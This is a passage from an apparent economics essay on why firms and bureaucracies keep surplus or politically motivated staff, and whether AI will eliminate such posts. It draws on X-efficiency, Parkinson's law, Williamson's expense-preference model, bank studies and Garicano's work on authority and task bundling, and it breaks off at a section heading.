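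In one of his cases, two oil refineries in Egypt stood less than half a mile apart, and for many years one had nearly double the labour productivity of the other. The worse refinery began to improve greatly, with the same workers, once it had new managers. He also describes how advisers from the International Labour Organization visited factories in seven countries, from Israel to Indonesia, and made simple changes to layout, work methods and pay. Costs often fell by more than 25%, without additional capital. But when advisers went back to some firms in India and Pakistan a year or more later, the managers had returned to the old methods.

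Leibenstein's explanation was that labour contracts don't specify how hard people will work, nobody knows exactly how much a given set of inputs can produce, and firms can't simply buy some inputs, such as management knowledge. If competition is weak, people will accept higher costs in exchange for less pressure and better relations with each other. He cited cases from Cyert and March in which firms let unit costs rise when profits were high.

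In one of his examples, electric locomotives cut costs by 67% in American copper mines, which first used them in the mid-1920s. Yet by 1940, less than a third of the locomotives in use were electric. Some mines may have had good reason to wait until their old locomotives wore out, and the Depression probably slowed adoption too. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that firms will adopt AI as soon as it is cheaper.

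Most of this evidence is about factories, not surplus office staff, and Leibenstein himself called it "spotty", but there is much more now. *Harvey Leibenstein, and an anomaly called X-Efficiency* (Frantz, 2018) counts about 300 empirical studies and reports an average efficiency of 0.8, meaning a typical firm could have produced the same output with 20% fewer inputs. Frantz supports the theory, and most of the studies he describes are of banks. These studies estimate the best a firm could do with its inputs and measure how far each firm falls short, but they rarely test why. A bank might fall short because it has idle deputies, old software or more difficult customers, so the 20% is not an estimate of political jobs.

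George Stigler, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, rejected this idea in 1976, arguing that what looks like waste is output of another kind. A worker who takes it easy produces less steel but gets more rest, which also has value. If one farmer harvests more than another from similar land, the difference may come from how much each knows about farming. *Waste* (Koskela, Ballard and Bølviken, 2023) quotes his conclusion that until economists are ready for a theory in which people don't maximize anything, "waste is not a useful economic concept."

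On Stigler's view, the vice provost's assistant does produce something, because the vice provost enjoys having one, and that enjoyment is part of his compensation from the university. If Stigler is right, vice provosts with large staffs should accept lower salaries than equally able ones without them. If their salaries are just as high, the university is getting nothing in return for the assistants.

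Caves and Krepps call a related objection the "Law of Cash-Strewn Footpaths", which holds that if a firm could save money by cutting its staff, somebody would already have profited by doing it. This is a good reason to be suspicious of very large estimates of waste, such as Simon's for his bank. The objection is less convincing when the only people who know about the savings would lose by revealing them.

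Perelman's *Retrospectives* (2011) tells the history of the dispute, and Koskela and colleagues quote his verdict that Stigler's "combination of brilliance and bluster mostly carried the day." In a letter about that article, Frantz agreed with Perelman that Stigler had presented no evidence against X-inefficiency. It is hard to see what evidence Stigler could have presented, because if anything that anyone enjoys counts as output, no observation could show that a firm was wasting money. Leibenstein replied in *X-Inefficiency Xists* (1978) that Stigler's plea rested in the end on nonscientific appeals.

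The disagreement affects what happens once software can do the assistant's work. If Leibenstein is right, the university can save the assistant's whole salary as soon as someone puts enough pressure on it. If Stigler is right, the university will have to give the vice provost part of that saving or lose him, so the post is harder to cut than it looks.

### Why threatened departments lobby hardest

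People also try to change how the coalition divides the money. Influence activities are the time and effort employees spend on swaying decisions about budgets, posts and pay. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design*, traced them to employment contracts that usually don't compensate employees for harm from decisions the employer makes after hiring them. When changing jobs is costly, such a decision can leave an employee much worse off. If managers have discretion over the decision, the employees it affects will waste time trying to influence it.

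An analyst who earns 100 a year and could earn 70 elsewhere would lose 30 a year if her bosses closed her team. If they are deciding whether to close it, it is worth her while to spend many hours on slides about how vital the team is. She has much less reason to bother if they are only deciding which team gets the better office.

Departments lobby hardest when they are under threat. Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992) concluded in *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes* that the prospect of decline and layoffs creates extra influence costs in organizations with several units. These costs would be smaller or absent in an organization that concentrates on one business. When head office has to choose where to cut, each division gains by arguing that the cuts should fall on another. They used this to help explain why firms tend to sell off units that perform poorly.

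AI could put many departments in that position at once, including some that have never had to justify themselves. These departments would also supply much of the evidence on whether the software can replace them. Cyert and March expected departments to bias the information they pass on when it bears on a decision they care about. If a compliance department runs the trial of software that might replace it, we should expect its report to dwell on the software's mistakes. The consultants who watched Simon present his program at the bank had a similar interest in finding fault with it. Cyert and March added that recipients adjust for the bias. So senior managers may also ignore a truthful report that the software doesn't work.

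A firm's overall prospects matter as well. *Influence Costs, Structural Inertia, and Organizational Change* (Schaefer, 1998) presents a model in which the influence costs of change are higher when the firm's prospects are better. This fits the common view that firms often change only after a crisis that threatens their survival. Meyer and colleagues argue that decline makes the lobbying worse. Both could be true if lobbying is most worthwhile for a failing unit inside a firm that can still afford to rescue it. Once the whole firm is close to bankruptcy, there is little left to lobby for. If so, a rich company would find it hardest to cut spare posts after adopting AI, and it is also the kind of company most likely to have them.

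Milgrom's remedy is to limit managers' discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to employees but little to the organization. For example, a university might adopt a rule that every vice provost gets exactly one assistant. The rule would preserve some useless posts, but it would prevent an annual fight over who deserves an assistant, which might do more harm than the posts. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) write in *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity* that the dominant theory in their field, which goes back to Ronald Coase, is that people tend to organize economic activity to maximize the total wealth of those it affects. Even under that theory, a university could sensibly keep an assistant nobody needs to avoid such a fight.

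Posts of this kind could survive AI because the rule already provides for them. Nobody has to fight to keep them, and anyone who wanted to remove them would have to reopen the whole question of staffing.

### The case for keeping some slack

Slack can also be useful to the employer. In the example above, if one of the six necessary workers falls ill, someone in a spare post may be able to step in so that orders still go out on time. AI may make this more important, because a company that has gone from six workers to three has fewer people who know the work if the system fails or the supplier withdraws it. An executive who removes every spare person after a quiet year may be short of staff when something goes wrong the next year.

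Spare time also gives people room to experiment. MIT Sloan Management Review's *If You Cut Employees Some Slack, Will They Innovate?* gives the best-known examples. In 1948, 3M began letting employees spend 15% of their paid time on side projects, and the company credits this policy with the Post-it Note. Google credits its 20% rule with Gmail, AdSense and Google Earth. These are the companies' own accounts, and few if any other companies have kept such programmes going for as long. Both examples also involve free hours for productive engineers, which is different from employing an extra assistant for show.

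*What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?* (Nohria and Gulati, 1997) summarizes the opposing view, that slack weakens the incentive to innovate and encourages wasteful spending on research. *Is slack good or bad for innovation?* (Nohria and Gulati, 1996) proposes that both sides are right, at different levels of slack. As slack increases, people experiment more, but managers become less strict about which projects should continue, so innovation should rise at first and later fall. Survey data on 264 functional departments of two multinational corporations showed this pattern.

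That evidence covers many departments but only two companies. *The relationship between organizational slack and innovation* (Terry Mousa and Chowdhury, 2014) examined the same question in a large sample of publicly traded American firms from 1993 to 2011. It found a similar relationship between financial slack and spending on research and development, even during downturns. But research spending is an input to innovation, not a result, and other studies of slack and innovation have produced conflicting results. It seems safe to say that some slack helps some firms, but I would not use this literature to decide how many spare people a particular department should have.

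### Why measures of slack miss political jobs

Researchers usually measure slack with ratios from a company's accounts, such as cash and other short-term assets relative to short-term debts, or overheads relative to sales. Otherwise, they usually ask managers questions such as how much output would suffer if their department lost part of its budget. Neither method counts political jobs, and the ratios can even move in the wrong direction.

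The company that has just adopted AI has slack of 450. If it keeps all of that money in the bank, a cash ratio will show a lot of slack, even though the company has no spare posts. If it spends 400 on four assistants, the cash ratio will show much less slack, and the assistants' salaries will appear in overheads alongside those of the accountant and the safety inspector, whom the company does need.

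Managers know more about spare staff than the accounts show, but a manager who has hidden two spare posts from the finance director may not admit to them in a questionnaire. Even an honest answer would not distinguish a deputy kept for show from one kept for emergencies, because this year's output would be the same without either.

Caves and Krepps found that personnel specialists had much the same difficulty. Teams do so much office work that managers can't observe what each person contributes, and they learn little about revenue by counting memos. The problem is worst for central management and its support staff, where one would look for an entourage. Caves and Krepps also cite the economist Sidney Winter's suggestion that administrators who look unnecessary to an outsider may be building capabilities that the firm doesn't need for current production but that preserve its value in the long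 run.

Counting people by occupation comes a little closer to measuring spare staff. Caves and Krepps compared 53 American manufacturing industries in 1970 and 1980. In the median industry, executive, administrative and managerial jobs grew by 20.6 percentage points more than output, while professional and technical jobs grew by 10.5 points less. Caves and Krepps did not settle how much of the increase in managers was excess staff and how much came from better ways of organizing the work.

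## Staff as a source of status and control for managers

Managers may employ more people than they need because they value the status and control that come with having subordinates. If so, AI that does the subordinates' work replaces only part of what the manager gets from them, and what happens to their jobs depends on how much the manager will pay for the rest.

### Parkinson's law

The best-known theory of this kind began with *Parkinson's Law*, a satirical essay in the Economist by the historian C. Northcote Parkinson (1955). He presented it as a scientific law that the number of officials grows at much the same rate whether their work increases, shrinks or disappears.

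He gave two reasons. One is that "an official wants to multiply subordinates, not rivals." Suppose an official, A, feels overworked. If he shares the work with a colleague, the colleague will compete with him for the next promotion, so he asks for two juniors, C and D. A single junior would share A's work and begin to look like his equal, whereas two juniors will each fear that the other will be promoted. When C also complains of overwork, A gets C two assistants, and then has to get two for D to avoid friction between them.

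"Parkinson's Law" also attributes staff growth to officials making work for each other. In its example, seven officials pass a letter around, redraft it and consult about it, until A, the most senior, crosses out the others' additions and sends the reply he would have written alone. All seven have been busy, and A goes home late. Software could do most of the drafting and redrafting, but the office didn't need that work.

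Parkinson's main evidence came from the Admiralty, the department that ran the British navy:

| | 1914 | 1928 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships in commission | 62 | 20 | −68% |
| Officers and men | 146,000 | 100,000 | −32% |
| Dockyard workers | 57,000 | 62,439 | +10% |
| Dockyard officials and clerks | 3,249 | 4,558 | +40% |
| Admiralty officials | 2,000 | 3,569 | +78% |

He divided the 78% by 14 years to get 5.6% a year, but the compound rate is 4.2%. He also showed that the Colonial Office grew from 372 officials in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954, although the colonies were becoming independent by the end of that period.

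These figures show that staff numbers don't always follow the amount of work, if the numbers of ships and colonies are a good measure of that work, which they may not be. Parkinson conceded that naval technology had developed rapidly during those years, but replied that the dockyards, which had to deal with the new equipment, added officials at only half the rate of head office. That isn't a complete answer, because new weapons might require more planners at head office than officials in the dockyards. Preparing a colony for self-government may also take more paperwork than ruling it.

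Parkinson also chose his departments, presumably because they fitted his argument. A fair test would take every department whose responsibilities had shrunk and count how many added staff. He had no records of who asked for the new posts or what they gained, so ambitious officials, unspent money or work he didn't know about could each explain the growth.

Nobody should take his formula seriously. It gives the number of new staff required each year as

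x = (2kᵐ + p) / n

where k is the number of staff seeking promotion by appointing subordinates, m the hours spent answering internal minutes, p the years between appointment and retirement, and n the number of "effective units" that the department administers. With ten ambitious officials, 100 hours of minutes and 20 ships, the Admiralty would need more recruits than there are atoms in the observable universe. A blog post, dorkscratchings' *Parkinson's Law* (2023), points out that the units don't match either, and substitutes ordinary exponential growth. At 5% a year, a department then doubles about every 14 years, which describes the growth without explaining it.

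Klimek, Hanel and Thurner (2008), in *Parkinson's Law Quantified*, built a model that does work. Each year a share p of junior officials win promotion, and each of them receives r new subordinates. A share γ of officials quit, and a share q of the juniors reach retirement. Then

juniors next year = juniors this year × (1 − γ + (r − 1)p) × (1 − q)

Suppose 10 of a bureaucracy's 1,000 juniors quit in a year, 50 are promoted and none retire. There will be 1,040 juniors the next year if each promoted employee gets two recruits, but only 990 if each gets one. So a bureaucracy of this kind can shrink as well as grow, depending on how often it promotes people and how many subordinates come with a promotion.

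The equation does not include the amount of work. Klimek and colleagues assumed Parkinson's claim instead of testing it, and they did not fit the growth model to staff records. But one way AI could matter in the model is if newly promoted officials accepted one person and one AI agent in place of two people. Then r would fall from 2 to 1, and the office in the example would slowly shrink. Whether officials would accept this depends on what they want subordinates for and what they would lose by insisting on two people.

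### How much profit a manager will give up for staff

In the early 1960s, the economist Oliver Williamson applied a similar idea to companies, where managers, unlike Parkinson's officials, have owners to satisfy. He used the term "expense preference" for a manager's willingness to give up some profit for staff and other spending that the manager values. Williamson (1972) explicitly includes this preference in the manager's utility function, a formula for how much the manager likes each possible outcome. Koutsoyiannis (1975) explains in *O. Williamson's Model of Managerial Discretion* that the need for profit limits what the manager can do, because shareholders and the financial market require a minimum for dividends, and a manager who doesn't deliver it may lose the job.

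In a simplified version, the manager chooses a number of staff, S, to maximize

U(S, π(S) − m)

where π(S) is the profit with that many staff and m is the minimum profit. The manager likes both staff and profit above the minimum. At the best choice, the benefit of one more subordinate exactly offsets the cost of the lost profit:

U_S + U_D × π′(S) = 0, and therefore π′(S) = −U_S / U_D

Here U_S is the manager's gain from one more subordinate, U_D is the gain from one more unit of profit above the minimum, and π′(S) is the change in profit from one more subordinate. Since U_S and U_D are both positive, π′(S) must be negative. The manager therefore keeps hiring after new subordinates stop adding to profit, and the last one hired loses the company money. For an owner who cares only about profit, U_S is zero and hiring stops when π′(S) is zero.

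Suppose a department has enough work for six people, some of it more valuable than the rest, and each employee costs 100. The manager is willing to give up to 35 in profit to have each subordinate. Later, software becomes able to do the work at a cost of 20 per person replaced.

| Subordinate | Value of the work | Change in profit from hiring, before AI | Profit given up by keeping the person, with AI |
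|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 150 | +50 | 80 |
| 2nd | 130 | +30 | 80 |
| 3rd | 110 | +10 | 80 |
| 4th | 90 | −10 | 80 |
| 5th | 70 | −30 | 80 |
| 6th | 50 | −50 | 80 |

Before AI, an owner would hire three people and make a profit of 90, while the manager would hire five and make 50. If the shareholders insisted on a profit of 60, the manager could keep only four people.

The fourth and fifth subordinates do useful work, but it is worth less than they cost. Cutting their jobs would lower output and raise profit, so these aren't political jobs in the strict sense. Jobs that do fit the definition appear in other versions of the theory, where managers hire people who add nothing at all. The economist Franklin Edwards called this "pure waste".

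### Two opposing effects of AI

Once the software is available, keeping any one of the five lowers profit by 80, including the first, whom even an owner who cared only about profit would have kept before. A manager who will give up only 35 therefore replaces all five, has the software do the sixth person's work too, and raises profit from 50 to 480.

Extra profit has the opposite effect. Suppose AI makes the company's factories much cheaper to run and the shareholders don't ask for the savings. Profit is now far above the minimum, so a little more of it matters less to the manager, who may be willing to give up 60 for a subordinate. The manager then hires the sixth person if software can't do the department's work. But if software can do it, the manager still cuts the whole department, because keeping the staff would take a willingness to give up more than 80 for each subordinate.

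The extra profit has to come from somewhere else in the company. Before AI, the manager chose five people and a profit of 50 over six people and no profit. With the software, six people still leave no profit, but five now leave 80. So when AI replaces only the manager's own staff, in this model the manager has no reason to hire more of them and a strong reason to have fewer.

An assistant kept purely for show, by contrast, costs 100 both before and after AI, because she has no work for the software to take over. Profits from elsewhere may even make her easier to afford. The model therefore implies that AI threatens surplus staff who do some real work more than those who do none, as long as the owners don't raise the minimum profit. However, a manager would have to want her very badly to have been paying 100 for her before AI.

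### Tests on banks with little competition

American banks offered a good test of expense preference, because until the 1980s regulators fixed key interest rates and restricted the entry of new banks. A bank with few competitors could earn more, and if its managers wanted staff as well as profit, it would spend part of the gain on a bigger payroll instead of keeping it all as profit.

Gropper and Oswald (1996), in *Regulation, deregulation and managerial behaviour*, describe how Edwards tested for expense preference in 1977 with data from 44 metropolitan areas. He found that banks in monopolistic markets charged higher prices and spent more on wages and salaries, but didn't report correspondingly higher profits. Two years later, Timothy Hannan also found evidence of expense preference in the staff numbers and payrolls of 367 Pennsylvania banks.

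A bank without much competition might have a larger payroll for other reasons, such as customers who expect more service. Hannan and Mavinga (1980), in *Expense Preference and Managerial Control*, accounted for some of these by also looking at who controlled each bank. In uncompetitive markets, manager-controlled banks spent more on the things managers tend to like than owner-controlled banks did. This is more convincing than Edwards's comparison because both kinds of bank could overspend, but only in manager-controlled banks would the managers have been spending other people's money.

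Gropper and Oswald list ten studies of banks and of savings and loan associations, which mostly make mortgage loans. Six found expense preference and four did not. In one of the four, Michael Smirlock and William Marshall studied 97 banks and found that market concentration had no effect on the number of employees after controlling for bank size.

Several of the studies compared two kinds of savings and loan association. Depositors own a mutual association but have little control over it, whereas a stock association has shareholders who watch the managers more closely. The usual test fitted one equation to both kinds and attributed any constant gap in costs to managers' preferences. Mester (1989), in *Testing for Expense Preference Behavior*, showed that this test is valid only under restrictive assumptions about costs, and that the data were inconsistent with those assumptions. For example,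 if mutuals have more small savers, they may need more tellers for the same total deposits, even if their managers are frugal. Mester's more general test did not support the earlier findings of expense preference.

The effect sometimes remains after allowing for such differences. In *Organizational Form and Expense Preference*, Hasan and Lozano (1999) estimated separate cost equations for mutual savings banks and commercial banks in Spain from 1986 to 1995. The average inefficiency score for non-interest costs was 0.127 for savings banks and 0.041 for commercial banks, and savings banks also did worse on staff costs alone. When Hasan and Lozano assumed that both kinds of bank used the same technology and controlled for other bank features, the effect of ownership was no longer significant. Separate equations compare savings banks mainly with the best savings banks, so their higher score could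 also mean that they differ more from one another than commercial banks do.

Gropper and Oswald provide the most useful estimate of the effect's size. They compared 1,327 small and medium-sized banks in 1979–80 with 904 in 1985–86, after Congress had removed many restrictions on competition. A bank of the same size and business mix had 2.6–3.2% fewer staff in the later period, or four to five fewer people in an average bank with 165 staff. Deregulation may have caused only part of this drop, because computers and cash machines were spreading during the same years and there was no comparison group of banks that stayed regulated. But competition may also have left some surplus staff in place. Gropper and Hudson (2003), in *A note on savings and loan ownership structure and expense preference*, found that expense preference also declined in mutual savings and loans, but they measured it through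 lending and deposits and said they could not be sure of the cause.

Studies of banks' overall costs also disagree. Berger and Hannan, in *The Efficiency Cost of Market Power in the Banking Industry*, found that American banks in concentrated markets were significantly less efficient, while Maudos and Fernández de Guevara, in *The cost of market power in banking*, found the opposite in 15 European countries. Low efficiency also doesn't necessarily mean that managers keep extra staff. Berger and Hannan's other explanation is that managers who face little competition enjoy a "quiet life" and don't try very hard to control costs.

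The evidence that some managers overspend on staff is respectable but disputed, and all of it is decades old and comes from one unusual industry. A reduction of about 3% is also far smaller than the 80% that Simon, the bank employee in Graeber's book, thought his employer could do without.

### Budgets and retinues

Government departments have no profit to give up in exchange for more staff. Niskanen assumed that the head of a government bureau wants the largest possible budget, because pay, reputation and power tend to come with it. The main objection is that officials can't keep the budget for themselves. A bigger budget usually brings more work, and a senior official may prefer money to spend freely, or a small office close to the minister. Niskanen's official also has no particular preference for spending the budget on staff. If AI halved the work, he would fight to keep the money but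 might be happy to spend it on software.

Graeber made a much broader claim, which he called "managerial feudalism". A feudal lord took a share of what peasants and craftsmen produced and spent some of it on a retinue. The retinue displayed his importance, and he could use places in it to reward allies and buy off potential troublemakers. Graeber thought large corporations now work in much the same way, because they increasingly make their money from fees, interest and political influence rather than from making things. He accepted that a manufacturer in a very competitive market can't afford to hire unnecessary people.

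Graeber, Parkinson and Williamson agree that superiors benefit from having staff, apart from what the staff produce. Graeber and Williamson also agree that keeping staff for this reason takes money that competitors and owners haven't already claimed. But managers in Williamson's model still have to deliver a minimum profit. Neither his model nor Parkinson's essay implies that companies have stopped being capitalist or that useless jobs have multiplied in recent decades. Graeber also thought that market reforms often create more layers of managers. The American banks had slightly fewer staff for their size after deregulation, which is some evidence against him, although the figures stop in 1986.

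His story of a tea factory near Marseille is closer to the second effect of AI in Williamson's model. The workers had improved the machines and sped up production by more than 50%. According to one worker, Unilever, the owner, spent the extra money on managers instead of raises, more workers or new machines. The office had had two people for years, and now it had as many as seven, who walked around taking notes and wrote reports for each other. Eventually one of the managers suggested closing the plant and moving production to Poland.

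The man who told Graeber this was occupying the factory at the time, so he was not a neutral source. If the move would have cut costs, the new managers may have been more useful to Unilever than he thought. The case also fits Graeber's explanation poorly, because Unilever makes products, including tea, and has competitors.

### Whether AI can supply what the superior wants

A large staff is a mark of rank because it is expensive and most people don't have one. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, are cheap and widely available. Hebbia, a company that sells AI software, writes that employers have just given every employee, "even the worst ones, infinite headcount and budget." If so, having many agents doesn't distinguish a manager from an assistant.

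A large allowance of computing power might work better as a status symbol, since it is still scarce. According to tianpan.co's *Headcount Planning When Compute Writes the Code* (2026), Nvidia gives its engineers token budgets worth roughly half their base salary. Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies charge. A director whose team had ten times the usual allowance could impress colleagues who knew about it, but visitors to the office would see no sign of it.

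People may also admire skill with agents. Sivulka, who wrote the Hebbia essay, estimates that only 1 in 100 employees knows how to give AI the context it needs (Fortune, 2026). But a junior employee can have that skill too, so it is a poor sign of seniority.

Loyalty is harder to replace. An assistant who owes her job to a vice provost has reason to take his side, warn him of trouble and follow him to another university. An AI agent belongs to the employer, which can read its records, change its instructions and reassign it to the next vice provost. Software also cannot replace a job given as a favour. If a manager creates a deputy's post to reward an ally or keep a critic quiet, the salary has to go to that person, so even an AI system that did the deputy's work perfectly would not serve the manager's purpose.

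Some bosses probably enjoy having someone to command. AI agents may satisfy those who like seeing their instructions carried out, since one person can direct many agents. They are less likely to satisfy bosses who enjoy deference, because an agent follows instructions from anyone with access to it, so its obedience isn't a sign of respect for the boss. The executive who rejected Simon's program seems to have wanted deference, if Simon was right that the consultants gave him a sense of power.

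Headcount can also support a manager's claim to higher pay, a higher grade or a bigger budget. If an employer's grading scheme awards points for the number of people supervised, a manager who replaces five people with software might drop a grade, and so has a reason not to propose it. Employers can change this incentive more easily than any other benefit managers get from having staff, because it depends on the employer's own rules. The scheme could award points for results instead, or count computing budgets as well as people.

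There is little public evidence about such rules. One blogger, writing on tianpan.co, says that engineering managers have built their careers around hiring plans. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees in 2025 that they would not get ahead by accumulating "a giant team and fiefdom", according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy Says the ‘Way to Get Ahead’ at Amazon*. His remark suggests that some people at Amazon thought they would. Amazon had also just increased the ratio of other staff to managers by 15%, partly by combining teams and demoting some managers. Neither the remark nor the change shows how Amazon sets managers' pay.

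In June 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer of the consulting firm West Monroe, who expects companies to want measurable business results from managers now that AI can pass information up and down for them. In April, Fortune (2026) had reported that the average American manager oversees 12 people, after three years in which companies cut middle managers. A team of 12 is therefore no longer unusual, and it doesn't indicate spare staff, because many of the remaining managers have taken over the teams of those who left.

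No company appears to have announced that it will pay or promote managers according to how many AI agents they run or how much computing they use. If one did, managers would have the same reason to waste computing as they now have to overstaff. Sivulka describes agents that call themselves repeatedly to make up for bad instructions, which he calls "spending tokens on spending tokens". A manager whose pay or rank depended on the size of the computing bill would have little reason to fix this. The subordinates would lose their jobs, and the employer might save very little.

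## Work that consists of authority, blame and settling disputes

When a university's departments ask for more money than it has, someone has to turn some of them down. This job adds to output, because teaching and research would suffer if the departments fought over the budget all year. The work is political in the everyday sense, and the departments that lose may think the person doing it contributes nothing, but the university isn't keeping the job for political reasons in the sense used here.

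Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, thinks AI will have great difficulty taking over such work. He argues this in Silicon Continent and in *Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book with Jin Li and Yanhui Wu. Like Cyert and March, he treats a firm as a coalition of people with conflicting goals, and he stresses that someone has to decide who loses.

### Why the decision might need a person

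Contracts settle some conflicts in advance, but they can't cover everything. In Garicano's example, a construction contract requires a building to be ready in March but doesn't specify what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. The manager decides, using what economists call residual decision rights, the authority over whatever contracts and procedures leave open.

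The idea comes from the economist Oliver Hart and his co-authors. He and Sanford Grossman argued that the owner of an asset gets to decide whatever a contract leaves out. In 1990, Hart and John Moore extended the theory to many assets and many firms. They concluded that assets that depend heavily on each other in production should have a single owner, according to VoxEU.

In Hart's theory these rights belong to owners, so a manager has them only if an owner delegates them. Under that definition an owner could also delegate the same decisions to software, so Garicano needs further reasons why a person must make them. He gives three: private knowledge, consequences and legitimacy.

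People withhold some of what they know from whoever is making the decision, because revealing it would weaken their bargaining position. The plumber might admit that he could wait until Thursday, but only to a manager he expects to return the favour. Garicano relies on the economist Kenneth Arrow, who wrote that trust saves a lot of trouble but is hard to buy, since anyone who has to buy it already has doubts. The Centre for British Progress adds that greater intelligence doesn't automatically produce trust. It also cites a finding that workers hide more of what they know when they learn that their data will train AI.

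Whoever makes a decision must bear the consequences. A court can hold a manager liable and a board can dismiss one, and the organization can then move on. People also accept decisions they dislike more readily if the process looks fair and someone is accountable for the result. Garicano thinks this is why organizations hold so many meetings, which he calls "rituals of procedural fairness".

If Garicano is right, some meetings that employees consider pointless are useful. But the same reasoning could justify almost any meeting. Researchers could test it by checking whether employees who lose out in a decision appeal, resign or stall less often when a manager consults them first than when the manager simply sends them the decision. Garicano's essay offers theory and examples, but no such comparison.

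### When AI takes a task out of a job

Even if a person has to make the decision, a firm may be able to automate all the work around it. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models this as a job with two tasks. AI can either assist with one task while the worker still does both, or do that task alone and leave the worker with the other. Which of these happens depends on how costly it is to separate the tasks.

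Suppose a tax adviser spends 40 minutes reading a client's records and 20 minutes giving advice. These invented figures ignore the price of the software:

| | Reading | Catching up on what the AI found | Advising | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 40 | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Adviser with AI as an aid | 15 | 0 | 20 | 35 |
| AI reads alone, easy handover | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| AI reads alone, difficult handover | 0 | 25 | 20 | 45 |

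The firm should let the AI read alone if catching up takes the adviser less than 15 minutes. The bundle is then weak, and the job shrinks to giving advice. Employment falls if cheaper advice doesn't attract enough new clients. If catching up takes longer than 15 minutes, the bundle is strong, and the adviser keeps both tasks and uses the AI as an aid.

Garicano and colleagues conclude that strong bundles help protect jobs and the workers' share of revenue. A strong bundle keeps a person in the job, but the firm may still employ fewer people. In this example, the adviser with an aid needs 35 minutes per client instead of 60, so the firm would need 71% more clients to employ the same number of advisers.

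The effect on pay depends on which part of the job AI takes over. If it takes the part that required years of training, many more people can do what remains, and pay falls. Garicano warned in a July 2026 talk that workers could be left with "shells of jobs", according to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026). Pay can rise if AI takes the routine part. Employment of American travel agents is more than 60% below its peak in the dot-com years, but average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. A reader commenting on Silicon Continent objected that the average might have risen only because the worst-paid agents left, in which case those who stayed may have gained nothing.

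A bundle may be strong because customers' needs are unpredictable. Wu studied a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used its own specialized AI model for two years. A senior manager there said that separating routine questions from delicate ones would require constant switching between AI and people, which would cost too much. Blame can also make a bundle strong. If a person signs a document drafted by AI and the result is a disaster, it may be hard to establish who was at fault. A signer who expects to take the blame will want to be involved in the drafting.

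### How firms choose the boundaries

Garicano and colleagues ask whether AI will break up an existing job. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, asks why its tasks were combined in one job. In his model, the most expert task in a job sets its wage. If a firm adds easier tasks to the job, it pays that wage for easier work, but if it gives them to someone else, that person has to reconstruct what has already happened. Firms draw the boundary where these two costs balance.

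Suppose a director costs 200 an hour, her assistant costs 40, and either can write a weekly budget briefing in three hours. The director's time would cost 600. The assistant needs two more hours to find out what happened in the director's meetings, but his five hours cost only 200, so he gets the task. Then AI becomes able to write the briefing from half an hour of instructions by someone who was at the meetings. Half an hour of the director's time costs 100, so she takes the task back.

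Gans finds more generally that automation can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to include the automated task. He also finds that a machine with standardized connections to the rest of the work tends to split a job, whereas one that requires the worker's own knowledge of the context can widen it.

AI can also change how work is divided between jobs without doing any of the tasks. If it only kept good records of the meetings, the assistant would no longer need his two hours of catching up, and the director could hand him more work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) describes how shorter handovers favor splitting jobs, while shorter tasks favor combining them.

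There is little direct evidence on which effect is stronger. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compared job postings on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Postings that involved AI listed slightly more tasks on average, and more often combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before. This suggests that clients are regrouping work as well as removing it. But freelancers seldom have authority over a client's staff, so the data can't show what is happening to managers.

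The protection a job gets from bundling tasks together could also end suddenly. In *Workflows and Automation*, workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, because the practice makes them better at the tasks it can't. Once the machine can do those tasks too, the firm no longer needs workers to get that practice, and it automates the work fully. A job that has barely changed after years of better AI may therefore be less safe than it looks.

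### Offices that outsiders expect

Organizations also keep people because outsiders expect them to. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that many offices and procedures reflect society's beliefs about what a proper organization looks like. A university, for instance, has to maintain the expected departments even if few students enrol in them. Conforming makes an organization look legitimate, which helps it get money and support whether or not the office improves the work. Since the expected structure may interfere with the work, organizations tend to run the work separately from it and avoid inspecting the office too closely.

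A bank's ethics office might be worth its cost even if it prevented no misconduct, because large clients might avoid a bank without one, just as customers demand paperwork from Graeber's box tickers. But if nobody inspects the office, nobody finds out whether clients care about it, so a manager who wants to keep it for the headcount can always say that they do.

The effect of AI depends on what the outsiders expect. Software can write the ethics policy, run the training and compile the annual report. If clients want to see a named ethics officer, the bank still needs one person, but perhaps nobody else in the office. Expectations may also change. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* describes a study of more than 1,200 managers and executives in which nearly one in four said their companies formally list AI agents on organizational charts. Meyer and Rowan's theory suggests that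 some of these entries are also for show, since listing an agent makes a company look modern even if the agent does very little.

The law requires a person for some tasks. In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano told Yascha Mounk that people have to use a lawyer in many situations. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandal at Enron, requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its regular financial reports. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially untrue statement, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. Under another section, an officer who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison.

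AI can't replace those two signatures, however capable it becomes, unless Congress changes the law. But the law requires the same two signatures from a company with 500 employees as from one with 50,000, and it doesn't specify how many people must work on the accounts. Before signing, many chief executives ask divisional managers to sign similar internal statements. That work is productive if the managers' checks catch errors. But if their signatures only give the chief executive someone to blame, the work protects the chief executive's position, and a post that exists only to do that fits the definition of a political job. AI would be a poor substitute in that post, because blaming the software would draw attention to whoever chose it.

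### How many people authority needs

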